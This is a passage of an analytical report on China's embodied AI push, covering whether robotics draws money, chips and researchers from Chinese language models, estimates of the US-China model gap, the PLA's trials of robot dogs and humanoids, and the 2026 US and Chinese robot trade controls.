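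The models' limits are clearest in physical work. In November's simulated humanoid test, even the best general models got no laundry into the washing machine. In their review *Key Challenges and Technologies of Embodied Intelligence*, Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026) of Tianjin University attribute these limits to the difficulty of collecting good data, building the models, and training and running them. A system threading a cable needs information about force, friction and slip, which people rarely write down.

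Physical data is very likely necessary for reliable physical work, although human video and simulation can supply some of it without a robot. The claim that intelligence in general needs a body has much weaker support, and the mathematics is evidence against it. The two claims are easy to confuse because a robot that drops plates looks unintelligent even when its model has planned the job correctly.

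The distinction also affects the race because designing and testing new AI models happens almost entirely on computers. An AI could therefore automate much of that research without handling physical objects. A self-improving system would then reach Zhang Bo's physical stage later, perhaps partly through its own research. Research in chemistry, medicine and manufacturing, by contrast, needs a person or machine to carry out physical experiments.

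Developers could test the stronger claim directly by training two otherwise identical models, giving one a large amount of experience from robots, and comparing them on tasks with no physical component, such as law, mathematics or programming. If the model with robot experience did clearly better, that would support the scientists who call embodiment essential. Hannas and colleagues cite no result of this kind. So far, researchers have measured transfer only in the other direction, from larger language models to better robots.

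## Whether robotics takes money, chips and people from large language models

Even if Chinese scientists are wrong about the role of the body in intelligence, the mistake may not slow China's work on language models. Robotics would set that work back only if both fields need the same scarce resource, robotics uses enough of it to matter, and whoever controls it would otherwise have given it to language models.

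Robotics takes a resource from large language models only if they would otherwise have used it. The trainers in Wuhan who steer humanoids through imitation kitchens cost money, but few of them would have designed language models instead. Robotics could more plausibly take money, advanced chips, experienced researchers and officials' attention, because both industries want them.

### Money

Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan ($13 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News, an average of about $40 million per deal. At that pace they would raise about $26 billion in a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The $26 billion would be about 3.5% of the four companies' combined $740 billion, so moving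 all of it into data centres would barely narrow the gap with them.

The comparison is rough because much of the American spending pays for data centres that also serve cloud customers, and robot companies can spread the money they raise over several years.

The robotics money is large, though, compared with what Chinese software developers have. Blaze Media's opinion article *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) puts DeepSeek's latest funding round at over $7 billion and Moonshot's fundraising at about $2 billion. Robot companies raised more than that in six months.

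The big internet companies together spend more than robotics receives in funding. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. That December, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026. At the current pace, robotics funding would reach 187 billion yuan in a year, about two-thirds of those two annual budgets combined. Both plans are old and actual spending may be higher, but robotics clearly takes a substantial share of Chinese technology investment.

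It is less clear that developers of Chinese language models are short of money. Moonshot recently scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a report in The Information cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot apparently had the money for the deal. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Asian data centres now have spare capacity because new American rules limit what they can rent to Chinese customers.

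Investors are funding language models too. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models on the Chinese market, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Their makers are in a price war, and the analyst Robert Lea thinks the industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. Money that left robotics might only fund more models competing on price.

The state also funds both robotics and large language models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through channels including an $8 billion state fund.

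American investors are also funding robotics. Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, and Skild announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation of about $14 billion. The Chinese developers X Square, Galaxea and Spirit AI are each worth roughly $3 billion. The United States has far more capital to spare, so it can more easily fund both robotics and large language models.

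### Chips

Nobody publishes a full account of the compute behind robot control models, but a standard rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a small piece of text or image), and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. The factor of 6 arises because making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct it takes about four more.

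The robot model is assumed to be the size of π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, and to train on 60,000 hours of recordings, the amount Robbyant's paper reports. If each second of recording gives one training example of 1,000 tokens, D is 216 billion tokens. The language model is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to Blaze Media. Its training text is assumed to be 15 trillion tokens, about what DeepSeek reported for its V3 model in 2024.

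| | Robot control model | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters used per token | 3.3 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 216 billion | 15 trillion |
| Operations | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 32 Nvidia H100 chips | 4 days | 9 years |

The last row assumes that each chip reaches about 40% of its peak speed. On these assumptions, the language model needs more than 800 times as much compute as the robot model. If the robot developer went through its recordings ten times, the ratio would still exceed 80. Both compute estimates leave out failed runs and experiments, and the robot estimate also leaves out the vision-language model that most developers start from. But the result fits chip developer Zhang Jianzhong's remark that many teams can train a vision-language-action model on a few dozen chips.

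If each of China's roughly 150 humanoid makers had 50 such chips, together they would have 7,500, enough to train the language model in the table in two weeks. In practice, many makers probably use models that others have published, and chips scattered across 150 companies can't work as one cluster. The large companies also have far more than 7,500 chips. In DigiChina's collection, Charles Sun of Yale writes that Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, though not all of them are suited to training.

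China probably loses more compute to poor organisation than to robots. Kendra Schaefer writes in the same collection that only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs in the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States. Many state companies and government agencies run their own small data centres, which compete for the same AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

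World models need far more compute, so they could change how much robotics takes from large language models. Qian finds that ByteDance and Tencent have invested more heavily in world models than other Chinese labs have. Some of that compute would serve robots and some would serve video products, so robotics' share is hard to estimate.

A shortage of chips can also push companies towards robots. For example, a founder in Shenzhen who can get only 64 advanced chips has no hope of matching Moonshot's language models, but she can train a robot control model about as large as those of most competitors. Her investors will see that she is more competitive in robotics. Similarly, Qian suspects that the embodiment theory appeals to China because the country is short of chips.

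In that case, the diversion claim reverses the order of events. The handicap in software came before the interest in robots, so giving up the robots would not remove the handicap. The dates are compatible with this, since Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and the city of Beijing named embodied intelligence as a path to general AI in May 2023. But ChatGPT appeared between those dates and drew attention to every kind of AI, and officials had other reasons for wanting robots, including a shrinking workforce. The shortage of chips is therefore probably one of several causes.

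### Researchers

The case that robotics takes resources from large language models may be strongest for people. Robot companies that want better AI for their robots need people who have trained large models on images and text, and language model developers want the same people. UBTech's offer of up to 124 million yuan for a chief scientist suggests that such people are scarce.

The number of researchers involved looks small, however. Unitree has about 30 working on predictive AI. Fifty companies with teams that size would employ 1,500, but few other makers are likely to have a team that large. Spirit AI's 1,000 recruits collect training data rather than do research. Many robotics specialists trained in mechanics or control and would not have gone to a chatbot company.

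None of the leading language model developers seems to have given up chatbots for robots, but several have added robotics to their existing work. Alibaba has launched a robot model called RynnBrain, and Qian reports that Z.ai has started to invest in physical AI while keeping coding agents as its main focus. A few good researchers have surely moved to robotics, and losing its best one would affect a lab, but there is no public count of how many.

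The supply of researchers is also growing. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's translation, calls for new university programmes in AI and integrated circuits and for an immigration system to attract skilled people from abroad. Robotics may bring in students who would not have chosen language models, in which case it would take fewer researchers from language models in the long run.

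### What the Five-Year Plan gives to software

The plan gives some indication of official attention. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the previous plan. Embodied AI has its own entry among the new industries, while software and computing have most of a chapter.

Chapter 12 of the plan calls for faster development of national data-centre clusters, with more computing capacity in suitable regions. It encourages the government to buy computing services and companies to lease computing power, and it calls for data centres to be sited together with green electricity. A separate box describes a national network that would monitor computing resources and direct work to where there is spare capacity. The plan provides only for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", the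 kind a lab needs to train the biggest models.

The same chapter calls for better model architectures, more efficient ways to train and run models, and both general-purpose and specialised large models. The AI entry in the plan's list of frontier research covers high-performance chips, basic software, model architectures, algorithms and data governance, but not robots. The drafters seem to see embodied AI mainly as an industry to develop, and chips and models as a technical problem to solve.

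The larger public sums also go to chips. Before the plan was adopted, *China’s next five-year bet on AI* (Arcesati) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was preparing up to 500 billion yuan (€60 billion) in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. That is more than five times what embodied AI companies raised from all investors in the first half of 2026. Sun adds that energy subsidies have reportedly halved the cost of power for some data centres that run Chinese AI chips, and that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in public purchasing.

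These measures work slowly, and they help language models more than robots because language models need the most compute. Schaefer argues that money can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips, which is why the plan concentrates on using existing hardware better. Officials can't quickly supply the advanced chips that software most lacks, so they can promote robots without neglecting software.

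At the local level, robotics may compete with language models for support. Officials have limited land, money and time, and a training ground full of humanoids impresses visitors more than a subsidy for renting compute. But some local plans, such as Minhang's, also fund compute, and local officials probably have little influence on how Moonshot or DeepSeek train their models.

### What Chinese labs are building

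The labs' output suggests that the industry is still interested in software. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a combined score, where it has 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65. The earlier Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and thezvi's *On Kimi K3* calls it the largest open model up to then.

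Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, within the same ten days as new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its price as $4.50 per million output tokens, compared with $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Alibaba usually publishes its models' parameters but has not done so for Qwen4-Max, and Tom's Hardware reports that users seem less impressed than Alibaba might have hoped.

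Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Z.ai trained the earlier GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese hardware can therefore produce a competitive model, though GLM-5 is much smaller than the models Chinese labs now want to train.

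Chinese models' share of the tokens that companies processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5% at the beginning of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures that @IT quotes. Much of the attraction is price, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all companies, so the rise is better evidence that Chinese models are good value than that they are the best.

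Chinese labs are also using AI to build AI. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, close to the share Anthropic reported for May. These figures don't measure research ability well, since a routine line of code counts as much as a difficult one. Qian reports that MiniMax also said it was near "infinite agent scaling".

The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, has gone further towards automating research. In September 2025 it described a "self-evolving closed loop", a system that records how AI agents use their tools on real tasks and feeds the recordings back into training. The system found more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days without human direction. The number alone is not very informative, because new architectures may be no better than existing ones. But American labs regard this kind of work as the beginning of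 recursive self-improvement, and the institute presented it in the language of the AI Plus programme. Qian argues that analysts who look only for American terms will miss such projects.

China also has many more serious developers than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese companies. Having so many developers makes the industry resilient, but it also spreads a limited supply of chips over many separate training runs, which may hold back Chinese software more than robotics does.

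### How many months behind

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model reached a score that a Chinese model has reached. Epoch AI, a research institute, applies this method to its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a fair way to estimate China's position, though it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla compares the longest tasks that models can complete half the time,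 measured by how long the tasks take a person. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with private questions.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier proprietary models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
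| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

Private tests are probably more accurate than public ones, because public questions can end up in training data and developers tune their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice and estimates that it is at least four months behind, with a best guess of six.

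The gap is clearer on difficult tasks. In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

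Measuring the gap in months can also hide changes in how much capability each month represents. In Mozilla's data, which end on 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on the Intelligence Index. By late November the difference was 18 points. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, which explains part of the increase, but American labs had also released several much stronger models.

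The most optimistic figure for China comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which found in October that Chinese models were only 3% behind on LiveBench, another public benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model on the list scored 83.4. Score differences are a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time, especially on a test where the leading models already score close to each other. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

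Overall, the best Chinese models were probably four to seven months behind the best public American ones in 2026, and further behind on unfamiliar or very hard problems. The gap seems likely to grow. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects it to widen in the near term, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

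### What explains the gap

If robotics were taking resources from Chinese language models, their lag should have grown as robotics funding rose fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag went from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, which could be a slight widening or a difference in method. The British institute's estimate fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months more recently, and the Bloomberg figures narrowed as well. This evidence doesn't support the diversion claim, but it is not conclusive, because money raised in 2026 may take a year or more to affect anyone's models.

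The best direct evidence comes from the delays of autumn 2026. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed the date. Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, which could push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027. The Business Times reports that people familiar with the two companies gave Reuters two reasons, neither of which involved robots. One is American limits on renting chips abroad, and the other is that American labs have become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

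These sources are anonymous and may prefer to blame Washington for their companies' problems. But Moonshot's behaviour fits what they say. It has been trying to rent compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It has also begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to use. A company that mainly lacked money or staff would be unlikely to take these steps.

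Chips are therefore the best explanation for the gap. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 quadrillion in dense work and has twice the memory. Huawei can make up some of the difference by linking many more chips, if it can produce enough of them and keep them running through a long training job. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether it can. GLM-5 shows that the approach can work, at least at a smaller scale.

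Distillation helps explain why the gap between Chinese and American models has stayed smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits its own changes to the architecture. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3, but that many of its gains came from the model's size. Losing access to answers from American models would hurt Chinese developers soon, because they use them to refine existing models. Chan expects the limits on compute to do more damage to the next generation of flagship models, which need very large training runs from the start.

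Capital matters mostly because it buys chips. The Americans' $740 billion buys more compute than Chinese companies could legally acquire at any price. If all export restrictions ended tomorrow, Chinese developers would still have less money, and the difference in spending would become their main constraint. Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal suggests that, for now, access to chips limits them more than money does.

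Robotics takes a good deal of Chinese venture capital and some researchers, but very few chips, the only one of the three that clearly limits Chinese language models. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many of the strengths Americans fear in China are not critical to progress at the frontier. If she is right, robots are doing little to help China catch up in language models, but that does not show that they are diverting resources from them.

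The conclusion depends on robot models staying small. If training a competitive one took 5,000 chips instead of 50, robotics would compete with language models for chips, the scarcest resource in Chinese AI. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba would probably face that trade-off first, because they build language models and models of the physical world with the same supply of chips.

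## Military use, import bans and export controls

China's language model developers are short of chips largely because the United States restricts chip sales to them. Since July 2026, the US and Chinese governments have also put limits on robots, citing national security. Chinese troops already train with robot dogs, some of them armed. Humanoid robots are much further from combat use, and China's new export rules do not cover most of them.

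### What a robot offers an army

A robot can scout a building, carry supplies or handle a bomb, and nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. *Large AI Models Drive the Development of Embodied Unmanned Systems* (2025), published in a Chinese science journal, gives the example of driverless vehicles that deliver supplies through chemical contamination or artillery fire.

Armies already do some of this by remote control. The operator receives video and sends commands over a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequencies. A machine that depends on the link then stops or loses its way, but one with a good enough model on board can finish the task using its own cameras. However, jamming also prevents the operator from correcting a mistake or calling off an attack. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control,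 which would require a jammed robot to hold its fire.

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an article on embodied AI on 5 April 2025. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer's summary, future machines would combine sight, hearing, touch and even smell with large models, and would adjust to the battlefield without waiting for orders, which would make them much harder to disrupt with electronic warfare. The article is a statement of intent and does not show that the army has such machines.

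Later Chinese writing is more specific but just as hypothetical. *From dance floor to war*, a Reuters investigation published by the Indian Express, describes an August 2025 paper from a National University of Defense Technology test centre. The researchers modelled six robots in two assault teams clearing a building room by room alongside soldiers, using equipment they expected to exist in five to ten years. They didn't specify the robots' weapons or how the robots would treat civilians. A July 2025 *PLA Daily* article discussed letting a humanoid fire on a living target once a person had verified the target.

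### What the army has tried and bought

Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents and found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit. The PLA has made more progress with robot dogs. Euro2day's *Chinese Army Tests a Robot Dog with a Gun*, based on a Financial Times report, describes one carrying an assault rifle in an exercise with Cambodia. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) includes PLA footage of soldiers training with robot dogs and drones.

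| Date | Trial or purchase | Machine | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Exercise with Cambodia | Rifle-carrying robot dog based on a Unitree model | Chinese state television |
| May 2025 | Tender for one robot, with installation and training | Humanoid | Procurement notice, outcome unknown |
| September 2025 | Tender for a perception and handling system | Humanoid | Procurement notice, outcome unknown |
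| October 2025 | Mock beach landings | "Robot Wolf" quadrupeds from another company | Chinese media |
| June 2026 | Budget of about $300,000 to collect and label training data | Humanoid | Procurement document |
| August 2026 | Combat training alongside soldiers | Robot dogs and drones | PLA footage |

The field exercises in the table all involve four-legged machines. The humanoid entries are only paperwork, and the sums are small. The $300,000 data system, for example, would cost about 1% as much as the civilian training centre in Wuhan.

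Televised exercises show that soldiers have handled the machines, but they are weak evidence of usefulness because an army chooses what to film. Starting with robot dogs has practical advantages. Juo-Min Chou, a defence researcher in Taiwan, told Reuters that robots with four legs, wheels or tracks would generally be cheaper and easier to deploy for reconnaissance and supply. A humanoid would have the advantage in buildings, tunnels and ships, where it could both climb and use its hands.

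The state-owned arms maker Norinco now has a full-size humanoid, Fuxi, which it advertises for sentry duty, reconnaissance and dangerous work. A person can steer it remotely, which makes up for weak robot AI but requires a vulnerable radio link. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in November 2025 that military use has "a longer road to travel", according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA Speeds Up Research into Military Uses of Humanoid Robots*. Wang also expects humanoids to "stream onto the battlefield" if the technology improves and costs fall.

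### Civilian companies and military customers

Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, and in 2022 it signed an open letter with American companies pledging not to weaponise them. Chinese state television has since shown Unitree's Go2 robot dogs alongside troops and shown a modified B1 firing a rifle, according to The Standard's *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of Unitree's new wheeled quadruped, which runs on Nvidia hardware, had appeared in military drills weeks before its launch.

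This doesn't show that Unitree armed the robots or broke its pledge. The Go2 costs $1,600, so an army can buy one and fit a weapon itself. The US Army obtained a waiver to buy two in September 2023. But the pledge gives little protection if the company can't control what buyers do. Unitree's founder also listed defence among the possible uses in his 2016 master's thesis.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, along with the lidar maker RoboSense, Alibaba and Baidu. Prothom Alo's *US says BYD, Baidu, Alibaba and other tech giants are aiding China's* reports that Alibaba and Baidu rejected the label, while Unitree didn't immediately respond. Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* explains that the listing bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with these companies but doesn't stop other Americans from dealing with them. Nvidia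 had announced a robot project with Unitree on 1 June.

### American controls from July to November

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate most robots because they contain a radio, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Companies need the agency's authorisation to sell them in the United States, and equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't be authorised. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a security finding the day before.

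The listing covers mobile robots over 2 kg that connect to a network or Bluetooth and navigate using sensors and AI software, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026). It includes humanoids and robot dogs but not industrial arms or other stationary robots, according to Humanoid.guide's *FCC humanoid robot ban blocks future foreign made models*. The listing applies to every foreign country, though China makes most of the world's humanoids.

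The ban mainly affects new models. Quartz (2026) reports that models the FCC has already authorised can stay on sale, owners can keep their robots, and the federal government is exempt. *Access-Based Trade Control* (Jiang, Xiong and Ye, 2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, adds that makers can update the software of authorised models until at least 1 January 2029. Makers can also ask the Pentagon for conditional approval of new models.

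China retaliated within days. On 5 August it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to the Shenzhen government's *Weekly Report on Trade-Related Measures* (2026). It also opened a national security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment.

UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) reports that in October President Trump called imports of industrial robots a threat to national security. These are mainly the factory arms that the July listing left out. Restrictions on them would probably hurt Japanese and European makers, which lead in high-end machines, more than Chinese ones. American factories would pay more for equipment they need to compete with Chinese factories.

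In November the United States limited Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia's advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). The limits target the rental of chips in foreign data centres, which Chinese developers had used to get around restrictions on shipments.

### What China's export rules cover

China's commerce ministry and customs agency replied on 30 November with Announcement No. 63. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for legged robots that reach any of the thresholds below.

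| Property | Robots that walk on feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | at least 80 kg with battery and rated load, or 65 kg without battery | same |
| Operating temperature | stable at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | same |
| Communications | radio set or satellite link | same |
| Top speed | at least 20 km/h | at least 25 km/h |
| Range | at least 15 km | at least 25 km |
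| Jump length | at least 60 cm | at least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | at least 30 cm | at least 80 cm |

The ministry's notice, which ITHome's *Export Controls on Some Legged-Robot Items* (2026) reprints in full, requires an export licence for a robot that meets any one (任一) of its criteria. A 30 kg robot dog that can run at 21 km/h therefore needs a licence, even if it can't jump and fails in the cold. ETV Bharat's *China Imposes Export Controls On Legged Robots, Related Technologies* (2026) instead joins the weight and temperature limits with "and", as if a robot had to meet both.

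The notice exempts robots with one or two legs unless they can combine into a controlled machine, so an ordinary humanoid can leave China without a licence, whatever its weight or speed. Robots that only roll, such as Robotera's parcel sorters, aren't legged robots. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times nevertheless describes the controls as covering "bipedal and wheeled machines" and some of China's most advanced humanoids. The notice doesn't define "radio set" (电台), which normally means dedicated radio equipment. If the term included Wi-Fi, nearly every robot dog would need a licence.

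The rule controls a joint only if its maximum torque, or turning force, is above 200 newton-metres and exceeds 100 newton-metres per kilogram of the joint's own weight. A torque of 200 newton-metres can hold about 20 kg at the end of a one-metre arm. A 2 kg joint that produces 250 newton-metres meets both thresholds, with 125 per kilogram. If the same joint weighed 3 kg, it would produce only 83 per kilogram and would not be controlled. The rule also covers only joints specially designed for controlled robots, so a joint for an exempt humanoid appears to be exempt too.

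Stan (2026), in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*, points out that the controls on software and know-how apply to every type of legged robot, so they still cover humanoids. The notice lists four kinds of software: operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to the cloud, and systems for collecting data and training models. It also lists ten technologies, including dexterous hands, navigation and robot swarms. The only research exemption is for movement-control technology used in basic research.

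The ministry says the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and promises to approve applications that meet the requirements, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). Bloomberg calls the move tit-for-tat. The choice of items partly supports both explanations. The army has used four-legged robots in exercises, so controlling them makes military sense, but the software rules go well beyond machines that soldiers use today. Exempting humanoids also protects a product that China is eager to sell abroad.

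### Who bears the cost

Chinese robot makers now face limits from both governments. Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers* reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia expects the American ban to have a "minimal" overall effect on them, because many had low hopes for the US market and were looking to Europe. The ban's effect should grow as authorised models age, since robots improve quickly and newer models can't enter the US without approval.

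The Chinese licences matter most to Unitree, which sold about 18,000 quadrupeds and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, though small models may fall below every threshold. UBTech, which concentrates on humanoids, says the rules won't directly affect its business, which fits the exemption.

China's export controls reduce American robot makers' access to Chinese parts less than is often reported. A company that makes heavy robot dogs may need joints that require an export licence, but Tesla can probably keep buying joints designed for Optimus. Access to Chinese know-how is at greater risk. A Chinese supplier could probably ship a finished robot hand without a licence but would need one to send the design files to an American partner. Customs officers can also hold a shipment if they doubt the exporter's declaration, and exporters must provide detailed specifications for goods close to the control thresholds,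 so even parts that need no licence could be delayed.

The controls could also limit software sharing. AgiBot publishes its simulation platform openly, and simulators for legged robots are on the list. The notice makes no exception for open-source code, so it is unclear whether Chinese companies can keep publishing such tools without permission.

American researchers depend on Chinese machines even more than American manufacturers do. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that US software developers rely heavily on Chinese-made robots to develop embodied AI. They can still buy authorised models, so the ban will affect them gradually. The effect could become serious for university laboratories, because no American company mass-produces a comparable robot.

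The November chip limits mainly hurt Chinese language model developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, since most robot companies train much smaller models.

### Which side has more leverage

For now the United States has more leverage. Chinese developers have no equal substitute for Nvidia's best chips, while American robot makers can buy many parts elsewhere at a higher price. Based on figures attributed to Morgan Stanley, a humanoid's actuators cost about $36,000 more without Chinese suppliers. Smart Analytics Global counted fewer than 600 humanoids outside the Chinese total in the first half of 2026. If all of them had needed the more expensive actuators, the extra cost would have been about $22 million, which a company like Figure could pay out of its last funding round.

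At a million robots a year, the same gap would cost $36 billion. Many non-Chinese suppliers are also not ready to make parts in large volumes. China's leverage will therefore grow if humanoids become useful, and the United States will lose leverage if Huawei's chips improve.

Rare earths may give China more power than the joint rules do. China dominates the refining of minerals used in robot motor magnets, so restrictions on them can affect Japanese and German actuators as well as Chinese ones. Beijing could also tighten the new rules by dropping the humanoid exemption. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China is "systematically identifying and controlling" technologies in which its companies play a key role.

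Each restriction also weakens the leverage of the country that imposes it, because it gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. American agencies warned on 30 November that Beijing was trying to stop US companies from doing so. The trade truce between the two countries is due to run only through January 2027.

### The argument over import bans

Supporters of the American ban have a reasonable security case. A mobile robot carries cameras into homes, laboratories and warehouses, and its maker can change its software remotely. A hostile government could use it to spy or cause damage, and factories that depended on Chinese robots would be vulnerable in a crisis. Supporters also have an industrial case. Boston Dynamics told Congress that low Chinese prices would drive American companies out of the market.

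But the ban is poorly suited to the security concerns behind it. It is based on where a robot is made, so it blocks a new Japanese model while an authorised Chinese one stays on sale with the same cameras and software updates. Testing robots' software and data connections would address spying more directly, though inspectors would have to repeat the tests after every update. Conditional approval could let manufacturers from allied countries sell their robots, but KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts* found that companies were still unsure how the exemptions would work.

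The industrial case for import bans depends on American companies using the protection to build factories, and the record is discouraging. The US Army funded a robotics research alliance from 2010 to 2020 that included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and Boston Dynamics. Pennsylvania researchers put motors in a robot's legs and removed the heavy central gearboxes, so the robot could sense the ground better. MIT developed the idea into the Mini Cheetah. Ben Katz, who worked on it, published its actuator design and found Chinese copies for sale online within six months.

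Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go robots matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree says it developed its motors and reducers independently. Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, says Unitree copied the design but credits the company with the engineering needed for mass production. The research was public, so Unitree did nothing underhanded. The United States had paid for the science but had not supported large-scale production.

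US federal policy has changed little on that point. The Army launched a humanoid competition in 2025 with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, far less than Chinese governments spend on humanoids. The House of Representatives has pushed for a review of the security risks of Chinese robots, according to an earlier issue of the Shenzhen government's weekly report.

Most of the experts Reuters interviewed supported the import ban but thought it wouldn't be enough for the United States to catch up with China. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, says the country also needs capital, skilled workers and parts suppliers. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis blames the American lag on venture investors' preference for software start-ups with high returns. If he is right, there is better evidence that software drew money away from robotics in the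 United States than that robotics has held back software in China.

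## What the emphasis does to timelines and to the balance between China and the United States

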